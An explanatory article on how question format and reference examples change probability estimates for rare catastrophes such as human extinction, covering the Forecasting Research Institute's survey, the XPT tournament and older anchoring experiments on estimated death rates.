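# How question format changes probability estimates for rare catastrophes

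## What it means to ask for a very small probability

Human extinction has never happened, and other global catastrophes are so rare that nobody can calculate their probability from past cases. Researchers therefore ask for estimates from members of the public, specialists in the relevant field, and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. The answers depend partly on the elicitation format, which is how the researcher asks for a probability, including the wording, the number scale, any examples shown beforehand, the time horizon and the order of the questions. In one survey of the public, the median estimate for human extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million, when researchers changed the number scale and showed examples of rare events.

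### One belief, five ways to write it

Suppose someone believes an event has one chance in a thousand of happening. She can write this as a percentage (0.1%), as a decimal (0.001), as a 1-in-X chance (1 in 1,000), as odds (1 to 999) or as a base-10 logarithm (−3, because 10 to the power of −3 is 0.001). If p is the decimal, the percentage is 100 × p, X is 1/p, the odds are p to (1 − p), and the logarithm is log₁₀ p.

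| Percentage | Decimal | 1-in-X chance | Odds | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | -0.3 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | -1.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | -3 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | -6 |

People often call the 1-in-X format "odds", which is slightly wrong. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, while the 1-in-X format compares it with the two combined. The difference matters for a coin toss (odds of 1 to 1, a chance of 1 in 2) but hardly matters for a chance of 1 in 1,000, which is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

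The logarithm is the least familiar of the five and the most convenient for rare events, since each whole step is a factor of ten. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed dropping the minus sign and using the scale to explain risks to the public. On this scale a certain event scores 0, tomorrow being your birthday scores 2.6, and being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4. Adding the scores of independent events gives the score for all of them happening, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Being struck by lightning on your birthday therefore scores 8.0, close to the 8.1 for winning the Powerball jackpot.

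### Why equal numbers can get unequal answers

The columns of the table are mathematically equivalent, but readers respond to them differently. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review of research on presenting numbers, that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as "5%" than as "1 in 20 people". Decimals may make a risk seem smaller still. *Frequency or total number*, a study of how people perceived COVID-19 risk, compared case totals, frequencies and proportions such as 0.0001, and found that the proportions produced the lowest perceived risk.

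The choice of numerator can also affect how large a probability seems. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked 63 patients of an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria was 1 in 200, and others read the equivalent 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", the first group rated the probability 3.8 on average and the second group 3.1. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared equivalent ratios in which neither numerator was 1, such as 3 in 48 and 10 in 160.

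The evidence is less consistent than a single experiment suggests. Schneider and colleagues also cite older work with the opposite result, in which "10 in 200" seemed riskier than "1 in 20". Pighin and colleagues point out that most earlier studies asked the same person to compare both versions, whereas their own participants saw only one. Replications of their effect have had mixed results. The effect may still extend beyond ratings to choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Scenarios* (Savadori, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) reports four online studies in which 1,039 participants chose between a sure loss and a lottery with the same expected value. Fewer people chose the lottery when its probability was written in the 1-in-X form.

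These studies all measure how people react to a number they are given. In elicitation, people start with a vague sense of how likely something is and have to produce a number. If "1 in 200" feels larger than other ways of writing the same chance, then a person filling in the X in "1 in X" to express a fixed, faint feeling of risk should pick a larger X, and so a lower probability. This would explain the direction of the difference in the extinction survey but not its size, because a shift of 0.7 on a seven-point scale gives no reason to expect a factor of 750,000.

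The answer box probably matters more. A respondent who thinks in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%, so she has to type decimals to give a smaller chance. Schneider and colleagues suggest frequencies for chances below 1% partly for this reason. In the 1-in-X format, every added zero cuts the probability tenfold, and there is no natural place to stop. A bigger X means a smaller chance, but some readers take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. No finite X stands for a probability of zero, so a respondent who considers the event impossible can say so with a percentage but not in the 1-in-X format.

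Habit may also contribute. A commenter under the forum post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* observed that people mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%, and see the 1-in-X form in lotteries. A testable guess is that people therefore have a different idea of a normal answer for each format.

The underlying problem is that people's beliefs about very small probabilities are weak. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point to people's long-known tendency to overweight tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them and to underweight or ignore them otherwise. Someone who has never considered whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 has no stored number to convert, so she has to make one up on the spot using whatever the question supplies.

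### Ratios and percentage points

If one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 2% and another puts it at 0.0002%, their estimates differ by less than two percentage points, about the same as the difference between 50% and 52%, but the first estimate is 10,000 times the second.

For small probabilities, the ratio is usually the better measure, because most uses of a probability involve multiplying by it. The expected loss from an event, for example, is its probability times the harm it would do. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a 2% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 0.0002% chance is an expected loss of 16,000. Under the first estimate, a programme that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk saves 16 million expected lives at $625 each, which is a bargain. Under the second, it saves 1,600 at $6.25 million each, which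 is 10,000 times as much per life, and a finance ministry could reasonably turn it down.

Format effects are therefore naturally measured in orders of magnitude, meaning the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two answers. A factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude, the 2% and 0.0002% above are 4 apart, and the drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million is about 5.9. Format sensitivity is the number of orders of magnitude an estimate moves when only the elicitation format changes.

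Percentage points are still useful for some decisions, such as whether a risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), discusses the choice between percentage points and ratios in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at around 0.3%. The gap is under three percentage points but implies a tenfold difference in expected damage, and Karger notes that the gap between 50% and 60% might matter less to a cost-benefit analysis. For an AI-caused catastrophe, which the XPT defines as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and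 2%. A government that wants every such risk below 5% would act on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, observe that cost-benefit analysis requires quantified probabilities, while setting priorities may require only knowing which risk is more likely. If a question format lowered every estimate a thousandfold, cost-benefit calculations would be badly wrong, but the ranking of risks would stay the same. A format that lowered the estimate for one hazard more than for another could distort both the calculations and the ranking.

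### Changing the format and changing the question

An estimate can also legitimately change because the researcher asked about a different event. A change of format keeps the event the same but changes the way respondents give their answer. "What is the percentage chance that humans go extinct by 2100?" and "Fill in X: there is a 1-in-X chance that humans go extinct by 2100" are about the same event, so anyone with a settled belief should give matching answers.

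Changing the date in a question from 2100 to 2050 changes the event being forecast. Extinction in 2070 would count under the first date but not the second, so the later date should get at least as high a probability, and a gap between the answers doesn't indicate confusion. This makes the time horizon awkward to classify as part of an elicitation format, because it is part of how a researcher asks, but changing it usually changes what she asks about. Changing the severity also changes the question, so the XPT's superforecasters were answering two different questions when they gave 2% to an AI catastrophe and 0.3% to AI extinction. Adding a condition, such as "if nobody regulates the technology", also makes a new question.

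A useful test of whether a rewording changes the question or only its format is whether any possible future would make one version true and the other false. The test is hard to apply when respondents may interpret the same words differently. The survey *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* compared asking whether humanity will "go extinct" with asking whether it will "be wiped out", since earlier polls had used one phrase or the other. Many respondents would take these as synonyms, so for them only the format changes. But a population that dwindled over centuries because too few people had children would go extinct without being wiped out. For a respondent with that future in mind, the question changes. Either effect could produce a difference between the two groups, and the averages alone aren't enough to separate them.

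The distinction matters because a pure format effect makes estimates inconsistent. If comparable groups give 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another for the same event, at least one answer is badly off, and a researcher can know this without knowing the true risk. Karger and colleagues recommend similar logical checks for extreme events, where evidence about accuracy is hard to get. One of their examples is a forecaster who gives war in the next three years a lower probability than war in any single one of those years.

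### Why no record settles it

Consistency checks can show that something is wrong, but not which answer to keep. Researchers can test ordinary forecasts by collecting many events to which a forecaster gave 10%, seeing whether about a tenth of them happened, and grading the result with a scoring rule. But Rowe and Beard note that there has never been a human extinction event, so nobody can establish its relative frequency. They add that any catastrophe that leaves no observers will be under-represented in the records available to observers. Most of the field therefore treats these probabilities as degrees of belief to revise in light of new evidence, although hardly any appears.

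Waiting until 2100 would not do much to show which estimate was better. If humanity does not survive until then, nobody will be left to compare them. If it does, the person who put the risk of extinction at 5% will have given survival a 95% chance, and the person who said 1 in 15 million will have given it very nearly 100%. Survival therefore favours the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.05, which would not change the mind of anyone who had a reason for the first.

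The XPT was partly an attempt to find out who is good at forecasting nearer events, so that their forecasts of distant ones could be trusted, but so far this has not worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, and reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The truth may also lie outside the range of the forecasts. Karger warns in the same interview that a forecasting exercise tends to suggest the truth is within that range without showing that it is.

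Formal calculations can also disagree widely. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two published estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. That gap is larger than the one in the extinction survey, and it came from the choice of inputs, so a wide spread between two estimates does not by itself show a format effect. To find one, researchers have to hold the event fixed, vary the format and assign respondents to the versions at random.

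### Why studies report medians

Comparing two groups requires one number for each, and most studies use the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. Suppose five people give 50%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The median is 0.1%. The ordinary average is 10.2%, almost entirely because one person said 50%.

Comparing question formats gives a further reason to use the median. If the same five answers are written as 1-in-X chances, the values of X are 2, 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. Their average is about 220,000, and a 1-in-220,000 chance is roughly 0.00045%. Averaging the percentages and averaging the X's therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 22,000, even though the answers are the same. A study that compared averages across formats could report an enormous effect that came only from this arithmetic. The median is 1 in 1,000 either way, because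 conversion reverses the order of the answers without changing which one is in the middle. (With an even number of respondents there are two middle answers, so the medians can differ slightly between formats.)

Averaging the logarithms would also reduce the influence of extreme answers, but it fails if anyone answers zero, because zero has no logarithm. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 5 of 157 XPT forecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and that 10 of 161 did so for extinction through nuclear war. The median can handle these answers because it only ranks them lowest. It has also performed decently on the XPT questions that have resolved, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

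The drawback of a median is that it shows only the middle estimate. If 51 people in a hundred say one in a million and the other 49 say 10%, the median is one in a million, which leaves out the much larger expected loss implied by nearly half the group's answers.

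## The survey in which extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey alongside the XPT to compare ordinary people with the tournament's forecasters. Karger told 80,000 Hours that it unexpectedly became his favourite part of the project. One of his colleagues, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one, and that its size surprised them.

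### The tournament and its comparison group

The XPT had 169 forecasters. According to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts came from universities, companies and think tanks, and had worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and climate change. About 500 people applied, and two analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

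Participants first gave their forecasts in private. They then joined teams on an online platform, where they read each other's reasons, argued and revised their numbers. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the institute paid cash prizes to the winners. The institute also set money aside to pay for accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, but a $10 bonus that depends on what happens by 2100 gives people little reason to work harder today. For the long-range questions, it therefore asked people for their own beliefs without a reward, and separately rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. The headline results are the medians of the unrewarded beliefs.

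The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe by the same date, the medians were 20% and 9%. For extinction through AI, the AI specialists' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be willing. Three superforecasters told him they would rather not join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Among those who joined, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

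For its comparison group, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered some of the tournament's questions in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction through AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger initially thought he might have learned as much by skipping the tournament and asking random people on the internet.

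### The same people, asked again

The institute then surveyed the same sample again, this time with a reference scale that listed ten events and their known probabilities. The events ranged from a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). After reading the list, respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

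| Group and format | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction through AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% (AI specialists) |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1-in-X after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimates of the risk of a catastrophe also fell sharply. For AI, the estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, which is close to the factor of 750,000 for extinction from all causes.

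The lightning example shows how badly the two sets of answers conflict. The median answer in the first survey made human extinction this century 15,000 times as likely as a given person dying from lightning, while the median in the second made it 50 times less likely. The comparison is natural for anybody young enough to expect to be alive in 2100, since extinction before then would kill her too. She may well have an opinion about which is more likely to kill her, but the two surveys rank the risks in opposite orders.

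Because the institute asked the same people twice, a difference between two groups of respondents can't explain the drop. But everyone answered in percentages first, and Karger's account includes no control group that answered in percentages both times. Some people would have changed their answers anyway on a second look, and others may have guessed what the researchers were after. People who are asked the same question again, this time with a list of very rare events, could reasonably conclude that their first answer was too high.

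The drop is in the median, which can change a lot even when few people change their answers. If 51 of 100 respondents had said 5% and the other 49 had said 1 in 15 million, two people switching from the higher answer to the lower one would have cut the median by a factor of 750,000. The first survey probably didn't look like this, since nearly half the respondents would have had to type something like 0.0000067 into a box for percentages. Respondents who answered 0% the first time don't explain the drop either, because they were already below the median. Most likely a large share of the sample lowered their estimates by a lot, although the two medians alone don't show how far the typical respondent moved.

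### Two changes at once

The institute changed the number format and added the reference scale at the same time, and either change could have lowered the answers. With only these two surveys, nobody can tell how much of the fall each one caused.

Two commenters under the institute's announcement disagreed about what lowered the estimates. One thought that a string of very unlikely examples would lower the answers more than the change in number format, and offered a small bet on it. The other expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because of the associations people have with each format. The first then proposed an experiment to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003% and a newborn becoming president at 0.00001%. Another would see common examples in the 1-in-X format, such as a die landing on five (1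 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

If the group with rare examples gives one in several million, even though it answers in percentages, while the group with common examples gives a few per cent, then the reference scale would be responsible for the fall. If the results are reversed, the number format is responsible. If both groups stay near 5%, the fall needs both changes, perhaps because people have to learn that a chance can be as small as one in ten million and also need a convenient way to write it. If both groups fall to one in several million, either change is enough by itself.

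Results in between are more likely, and logarithms help divide the drop between the examples and the number format. If people who see the rare examples and answer in percentages give a median of 0.005%, that is a thousandth of 5%, so the examples alone would account for 3 of the 5.9 orders of magnitude. The other 2.9 would come from the format or from its interaction with the examples.

The proposal has one flaw: a group given the 1-in-X format with common examples would differ from the first survey in both format and examples, since that survey had no examples. The common examples might raise the answers. If the group gave 2%, the format could have had no effect, or it could have lowered the answers and the examples raised them again. An experiment with six groups would be cleaner.

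| | No examples | Common examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | first survey: 5% | not yet tried | forum proposal |
| 1-in-X | not yet tried | forum proposal | second survey: 1 in 15 million |

The most informative untested combination is probably the 1-in-X format with no examples, because it differs from the first survey only in number format.

### What the list did to the answers

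The institute ran one variation on the public survey. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the team went back with a reference scale that left out the rarest events, and several respondents chose the lowest number they could see. He wasn't sure how to interpret their answers. He said these people might be very badly calibrated, or they might be trying to tell the researchers that the risk is very low. He gave neither a count nor a new median, so "several" could be a small part of the sample.

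Even so, the result makes it harder to treat 1 in 15 million as a belief. A person who thinks the chance is 1 in 15 million should give that answer whether the list stops at 1 in 10 million or at 1 in 300,000. If her estimate rises when the researchers delete the smallest probabilities from the list, she was using the list to produce it.

This looks like anchoring, in which a number seen before answering pulls the answer towards itself. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers it the best explanation of the gap between the two surveys. In one well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after watching a roulette wheel stop at a high number. Older experiments found a similar effect on estimates of deaths from various causes, for which the true figures are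 known. titotal also argues that anchoring may have distorted the first survey, because asking for a percentage may itself push answers up to 1% or more. If so, neither the 5% nor the 1 in 15 million estimate is an unprompted belief.

Anchoring on the list of examples doesn't fully fit the data. The list ran from 1 in 2, a coin flip, to 1 in 10 million, and it isn't obvious why the low end should influence people more than the high end. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was also lower than anything on the list, and an anchor should pull answers towards itself but not past it. Respondents may have anchored on a number they remembered. titotal suggests that the words "1 in" bring lotteries to mind, and the chance of winning a big jackpot is well below 1 in 10 million. If so, the number format mattered at least as much as the examples.

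Another explanation is that some respondents start with a verbal judgment and then look for a number to match it. One forum commenter suspected that some people want to say that extinction through AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and that the numbers they give vary wildly with the format. To this commenter, 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one. Such a respondent picks a number that seems small on the scale in front of her. In percentages, that might be 1% or 2%. After a list that ends with a newborn becoming president, it is around 1 in 10 million, or even less if she wants to say that extinction is less likely than everything she has just read. This accounts for the respondents who chose the lowest number on the shortened list and those who went past the end of the original one.

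Karger's favourite illustration is an interview that Lina Khan gave to a *New York Times* podcast when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls it, the hosts asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she answered that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk. They asked whether she meant zero. She said no, maybe 15%. That is about the chance of rolling a six, and few people would board a plane that had a 15% chance of crashing. Yet she seems to have thought it was an ordinary way to say she wasn't too worried.

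A similar pattern appears in an earlier poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation. It asked about extinction from AI by 2100, and the most common answer was about 1%, though the median was around 15%. A cluster at 1% would be expected if people who meant "hardly any chance" chose the smallest whole percentage above zero. But this explanation fits less well with the half of respondents who gave 15% or more, or the half of the institute's sample who gave 5% or more. People who only wanted a small-looking percentage could have chosen a lower one.

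titotal has a suggestion that may cover these people, which he calls humility bias. His example is a man named Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a giant eruption in the next 50 years, Ed reasons that it would be arrogant for someone so ignorant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. It is easy to imagine people reasoning about extinction in the same way. Humility of this kind may itself depend on the number format. With percentages, a 1% chance of disaster is visibly a 99% claim to know better, whereas "1 in a million" doesn't remind anyone that she has just claimed to be 99.9999% certain of survival.

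The anchoring and wording explanations overlap, but an experiment could distinguish them by asking respondents to choose a phrase such as "very unlikely" or "about even" along with each number. If the phrases stay the same while the numbers fall by six orders of magnitude, people are translating one stable attitude onto two scales. In that case, those who chose "about even" should write something near 1 in 2 in the new format. If anchoring is at work, their answers should be lower too, and an irrelevant number from a roulette wheel should also have some effect. On the evidence so far, translation from words explains more, because it predicts both the answers at the bottom of the list and those below it.

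### Were the percentages simply too high?

The second survey may have been an improvement. The institute added the examples hoping to get better forecasts, and Karger's reason for expecting them to help is plausible. People seldom encounter very rare events in daily life, so most have no feeling for one in a million or one in ten thousand, and he suspects that many can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. If he is right, the people who said 5% in the first survey were misusing the scale, and they learned how it works from the examples.

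Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking for the chance that a given person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000, which is at least 20 times her first guess and close to her second.

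The example supports reference scales, but it doesn't particularly support the low numbers in the second survey. Rodriguez's first answer, given in the 1-in-X format, was far too low. The reference event helped by leading her to raise it, and because she knew something about both lightning and stings, she could rank them. Karger himself pointed out that one success doesn't show that the method works on average, and that it is hard to justify extending it from events with a track record to events without one. A respondent who ranks extinction through AI below lightning has much less knowledge to rely on than Rodriguez had.

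The choice of events on the list may matter as much as their probabilities. The frequencies for a coin, a lightning strike and a future president all come from many past cases. A list of large historical disasters, with the share of past centuries in which each kind occurred, would also consist of real frequencies, but it would suggest a very different range of answers. Respondents can't tell from a reference scale which events extinction should be compared with.

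It is also unclear whether 1 in 15 million is a sensible estimate. Someone might think there is a 1% chance of a large nuclear war by 2100, which is not an alarmist view. If she also puts the risk of extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million, she has to believe that such a war would wipe out humanity in fewer than one case in 150,000, even before allowing for pandemics or AI. That can be defended on the grounds that humans live almost everywhere and some would surely survive, but it is a very confident claim, and most people filling in an online questionnaire have probably not worked it out. The 5% estimate has a similar problem. Over eight decades, it is an average risk of about 1 in 1,600 a year, or roughly a 1% chance that everyone is dead within the next 16 years. Many people who answered 5% would presumably be startled by that implication.

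As titotal observes, both sets of answers may be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If the true risk were about 1 in 17,000, halfway between the public's two medians on a logarithmic scale, each median would be off by a factor of nearly 900, in opposite directions. So the examples may have moved people in the right direction but much too far. Shortening the list of examples in the follow-up changed some respondents' answers, which suggests that this happened to at least some of them.

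Karger's team shortened the list, which showed that some answers depend on where it ends. The institute could test the correction hypothesis directly by lengthening the list to see whether the answers settle. If the institute added events with chances of 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion, people who had learned to express a real belief would still say 1 in 15 million, since the scale already went nearly that far. The estimates of people who only meant "less likely than the rarest event listed" would fall by another few orders of magnitude.

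### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

Nobody treats the public's estimate of extinction risk as authoritative, so the second survey matters mainly because it casts doubt on the estimates that people do cite, such as the 3% from AI specialists. When asked for percentages, the public gave roughly the same numbers as the specialists and the superforecasters, but adding a list of ten events made the public's numbers collapse. Karger thinks this should give pause to anyone who believes the 3% or the 0.38% is correct.

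The institute staff member who commented on the announcement thought the effect was probably weaker for the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed views on these subjects, so the question had less influence on their answers. The superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public and less likely to make mistakes when the number format changes. A superforecaster who thinks the probability is 0.5% can work out that this is 1 in 200, and would notice if she were about to write 1 in 20 million.

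Some evidence supports this. On the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did substantially better than the public. Both groups have also given very small probabilities. In the XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. AI experts' answers to a similar short-range question, plotted by titotal, range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. Since the experts could give such small probabilities, their 3% for 2100 was not merely the lowest number they knew how to write.

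*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, also did not materially change the views of AI specialists or superforecasters. During the tournament, the specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction through AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Those are changes of 0.3 and about 0.1 orders of magnitude, while a page of examples and a new answer box moved the public's estimate by 5.8.

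But people can resist an argument without having a precise number in mind. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody was going to embarrass them with the true answer. A person can be convinced that AI is dangerous and still have little idea whether "dangerous" means 3% or 0.03%. If 1 in 1,000 sounds alarming to her in the new format, as it did to the commenter on the forum, she can write that without feeling that she has changed her view, even though her estimate has fallen by a factor of 30.

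Other people's estimates may also have influenced the experts. The background notes that XPT participants received on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Karger remembers an expert who based his forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. An expert who borrowed an estimate this way would probably give an equivalent answer in a different format, whether or not the estimate was accurate, because anyone who remembers a figure can convert it.

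The commenter who had first raised the problem accepted that experts' estimates would move less than the public's, and superforecasters' less again, but replied that the drops could still be large. Superforecasters' estimates might fall by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, and everything the institute's employee had said would still be true. In that case, the AI specialists' 3% would become 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 0.00038%, or about 1 in 260,000. The eightfold gap between the two groups, which the tournament spent months trying to explain, would disappear, and the specialists would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. Even if only the specialists' estimate fell, a drop of one order of magnitude, to 0.3%, would put it below the superforecasters' present figure.

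Superforecasters may not be the steadier group. If format effects come mainly from people translating "very unlikely" into a number that looks small, answers could change most among those who think the risk is very small, which describes superforecasters better than AI specialists. A worried specialist given the 1-in-X format might write 1 in 20 to make sure nobody missed the point, while a superforecaster who had typed 0.3% might decide that 1 in 100,000 was closer to what she had meant. The gap between the groups would then grow. The experiment is worth running because the numeracy and wording explanations predict different results.

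In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters, though it might do so. No test on either group seems to have been published since. Such a test would cost little compared with the tournament, but the XPT's own participants would make poor subjects because they spent months defending a percentage. Someone who remembers arguing for 3% will simply convert it to 1 in 33, which wouldn't show whether the format affects her judgment. The researchers would do better to recruit specialists who have never published or defended a number, assign the formats at random, and ask about extinction before anyone has shown them what other people think.

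## Earlier experiments on known causes of death and violence

More than forty years before the XPT, psychologists studied people's estimates of how many Americans die each year from causes such as botulism and diabetes. Those estimates could be checked against public records, whereas nobody can check whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is closer to the real chance of extinction. Later experiments, on violence by psychiatric patients, also tested how much the answer scale affects professionals' estimates.

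### One true statistic, forty guesses

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper and asked them how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, ranging from smallpox (none) to all diseases combined (about 1.7 million). The researchers gave each person one roughly correct figure to start from. They told 40 people that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 a year, and the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. Participants then estimated deaths from the other 40 causes and could revise their answers until the whole list looked consistent to them.

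The researchers excluded four people with extreme answers and compared the groups' geometric means, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. The group that started from car deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate, starting from 50,000 car deaths | Estimate, starting from 1,000 electrocutions | Ratio of estimates |
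|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.3 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 | 0.9 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 2.3 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 | 1.1 |

The starting figures differed by a factor of 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Excluding the two causes that supplied those figures, the median gap between the groups' estimates was a factor of about 2, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, this was about a fifth of the gap between the starting figures. The effect was largest for rare causes. The car group's estimates for botulism, fireworks, polio and vitamin poisoning were more than four times the electrocution group's, while the two groups' estimates for cancer and heart disease were within about 20% of each other. People presumably have a firmer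 idea of how many others die of cancer than from fireworks, so they rely less on the starting figure when estimating cancer deaths.

Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, but the switch from overestimating to underestimating came at around 800 deaths a year for the car group and around 250 for the electrocution group. A researcher could therefore have concluded that people overestimate or underestimate a cause that kills 500 people a year, depending on which statistic she gave them first.

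Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the number they are given and don't adjust it far enough. This number was a more reasonable starting point than one from a roulette wheel because it was relevant. Someone who doesn't know how many people die of botulism can work out that it must be far fewer than the 50,000 who die on the roads. They still have to guess how many fewer, and they would have guessed differently if they had started from 1,000.

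The two groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between their estimates was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In a separate experiment, 111 students compared pairs of causes, saying which was the more likely cause of death and how many times more likely it was. Their ratios correlated strongly with those implied by the direct estimates, at 0.94 for the car group and 0.93 for the electrocution group.

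But this stable order was wrong in places. Both groups put accidents far above stroke, even though stroke killed nearly twice as many people, and put botulism above lightning, though lightning killed about fifty times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues attribute errors like these partly to news coverage and the vividness of some deaths. Pachur (2024) re-examines that conclusion in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*. That dispute is about which causes people misjudge, and it doesn't affect the comparison between the two starting figures.

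### How deadly is diabetes?

In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked 158 people how deadly 20 conditions, from dental problems to cancer, are to those who have them. Everyone received the same background figures on American deaths, but each person answered in one of four formats. Simple arithmetic converts an answer in any format into a yearly death rate per 100,000 people with the condition. The results for diabetes were as follows.

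| Format | Question | Correct answer | Typical answer | Implied deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate | Of every 100,000 people with diabetes, how many die of it in a year? | 800 | 487 | 487 |
| Number of deaths | About 4.5 million people had diabetes last year. How many died of it? | 36,000 | about 4,500 | 101 |
| Survivors per death | For each person who dies of diabetes, how many have it and survive the year? | 124 | about 1,900 | 52 |
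| Number of survivors | 36,000 people die of diabetes in a year. How many have it and survive? | 4,460,000 | about 600,000 | 5,666 |

The typical answers are geometric means, and the last three are calculated back from the implied rates. About 4,500 deaths among 4.5 million people is 0.1%, or 101 in 100,000 before rounding. If 1,900 people survive for each one who dies, the death rate is 1 in 1,901, or about 52 in 100,000. If 36,000 die and 600,000 survive, the death rate is 36,000 out of 636,000, or 5.7%.

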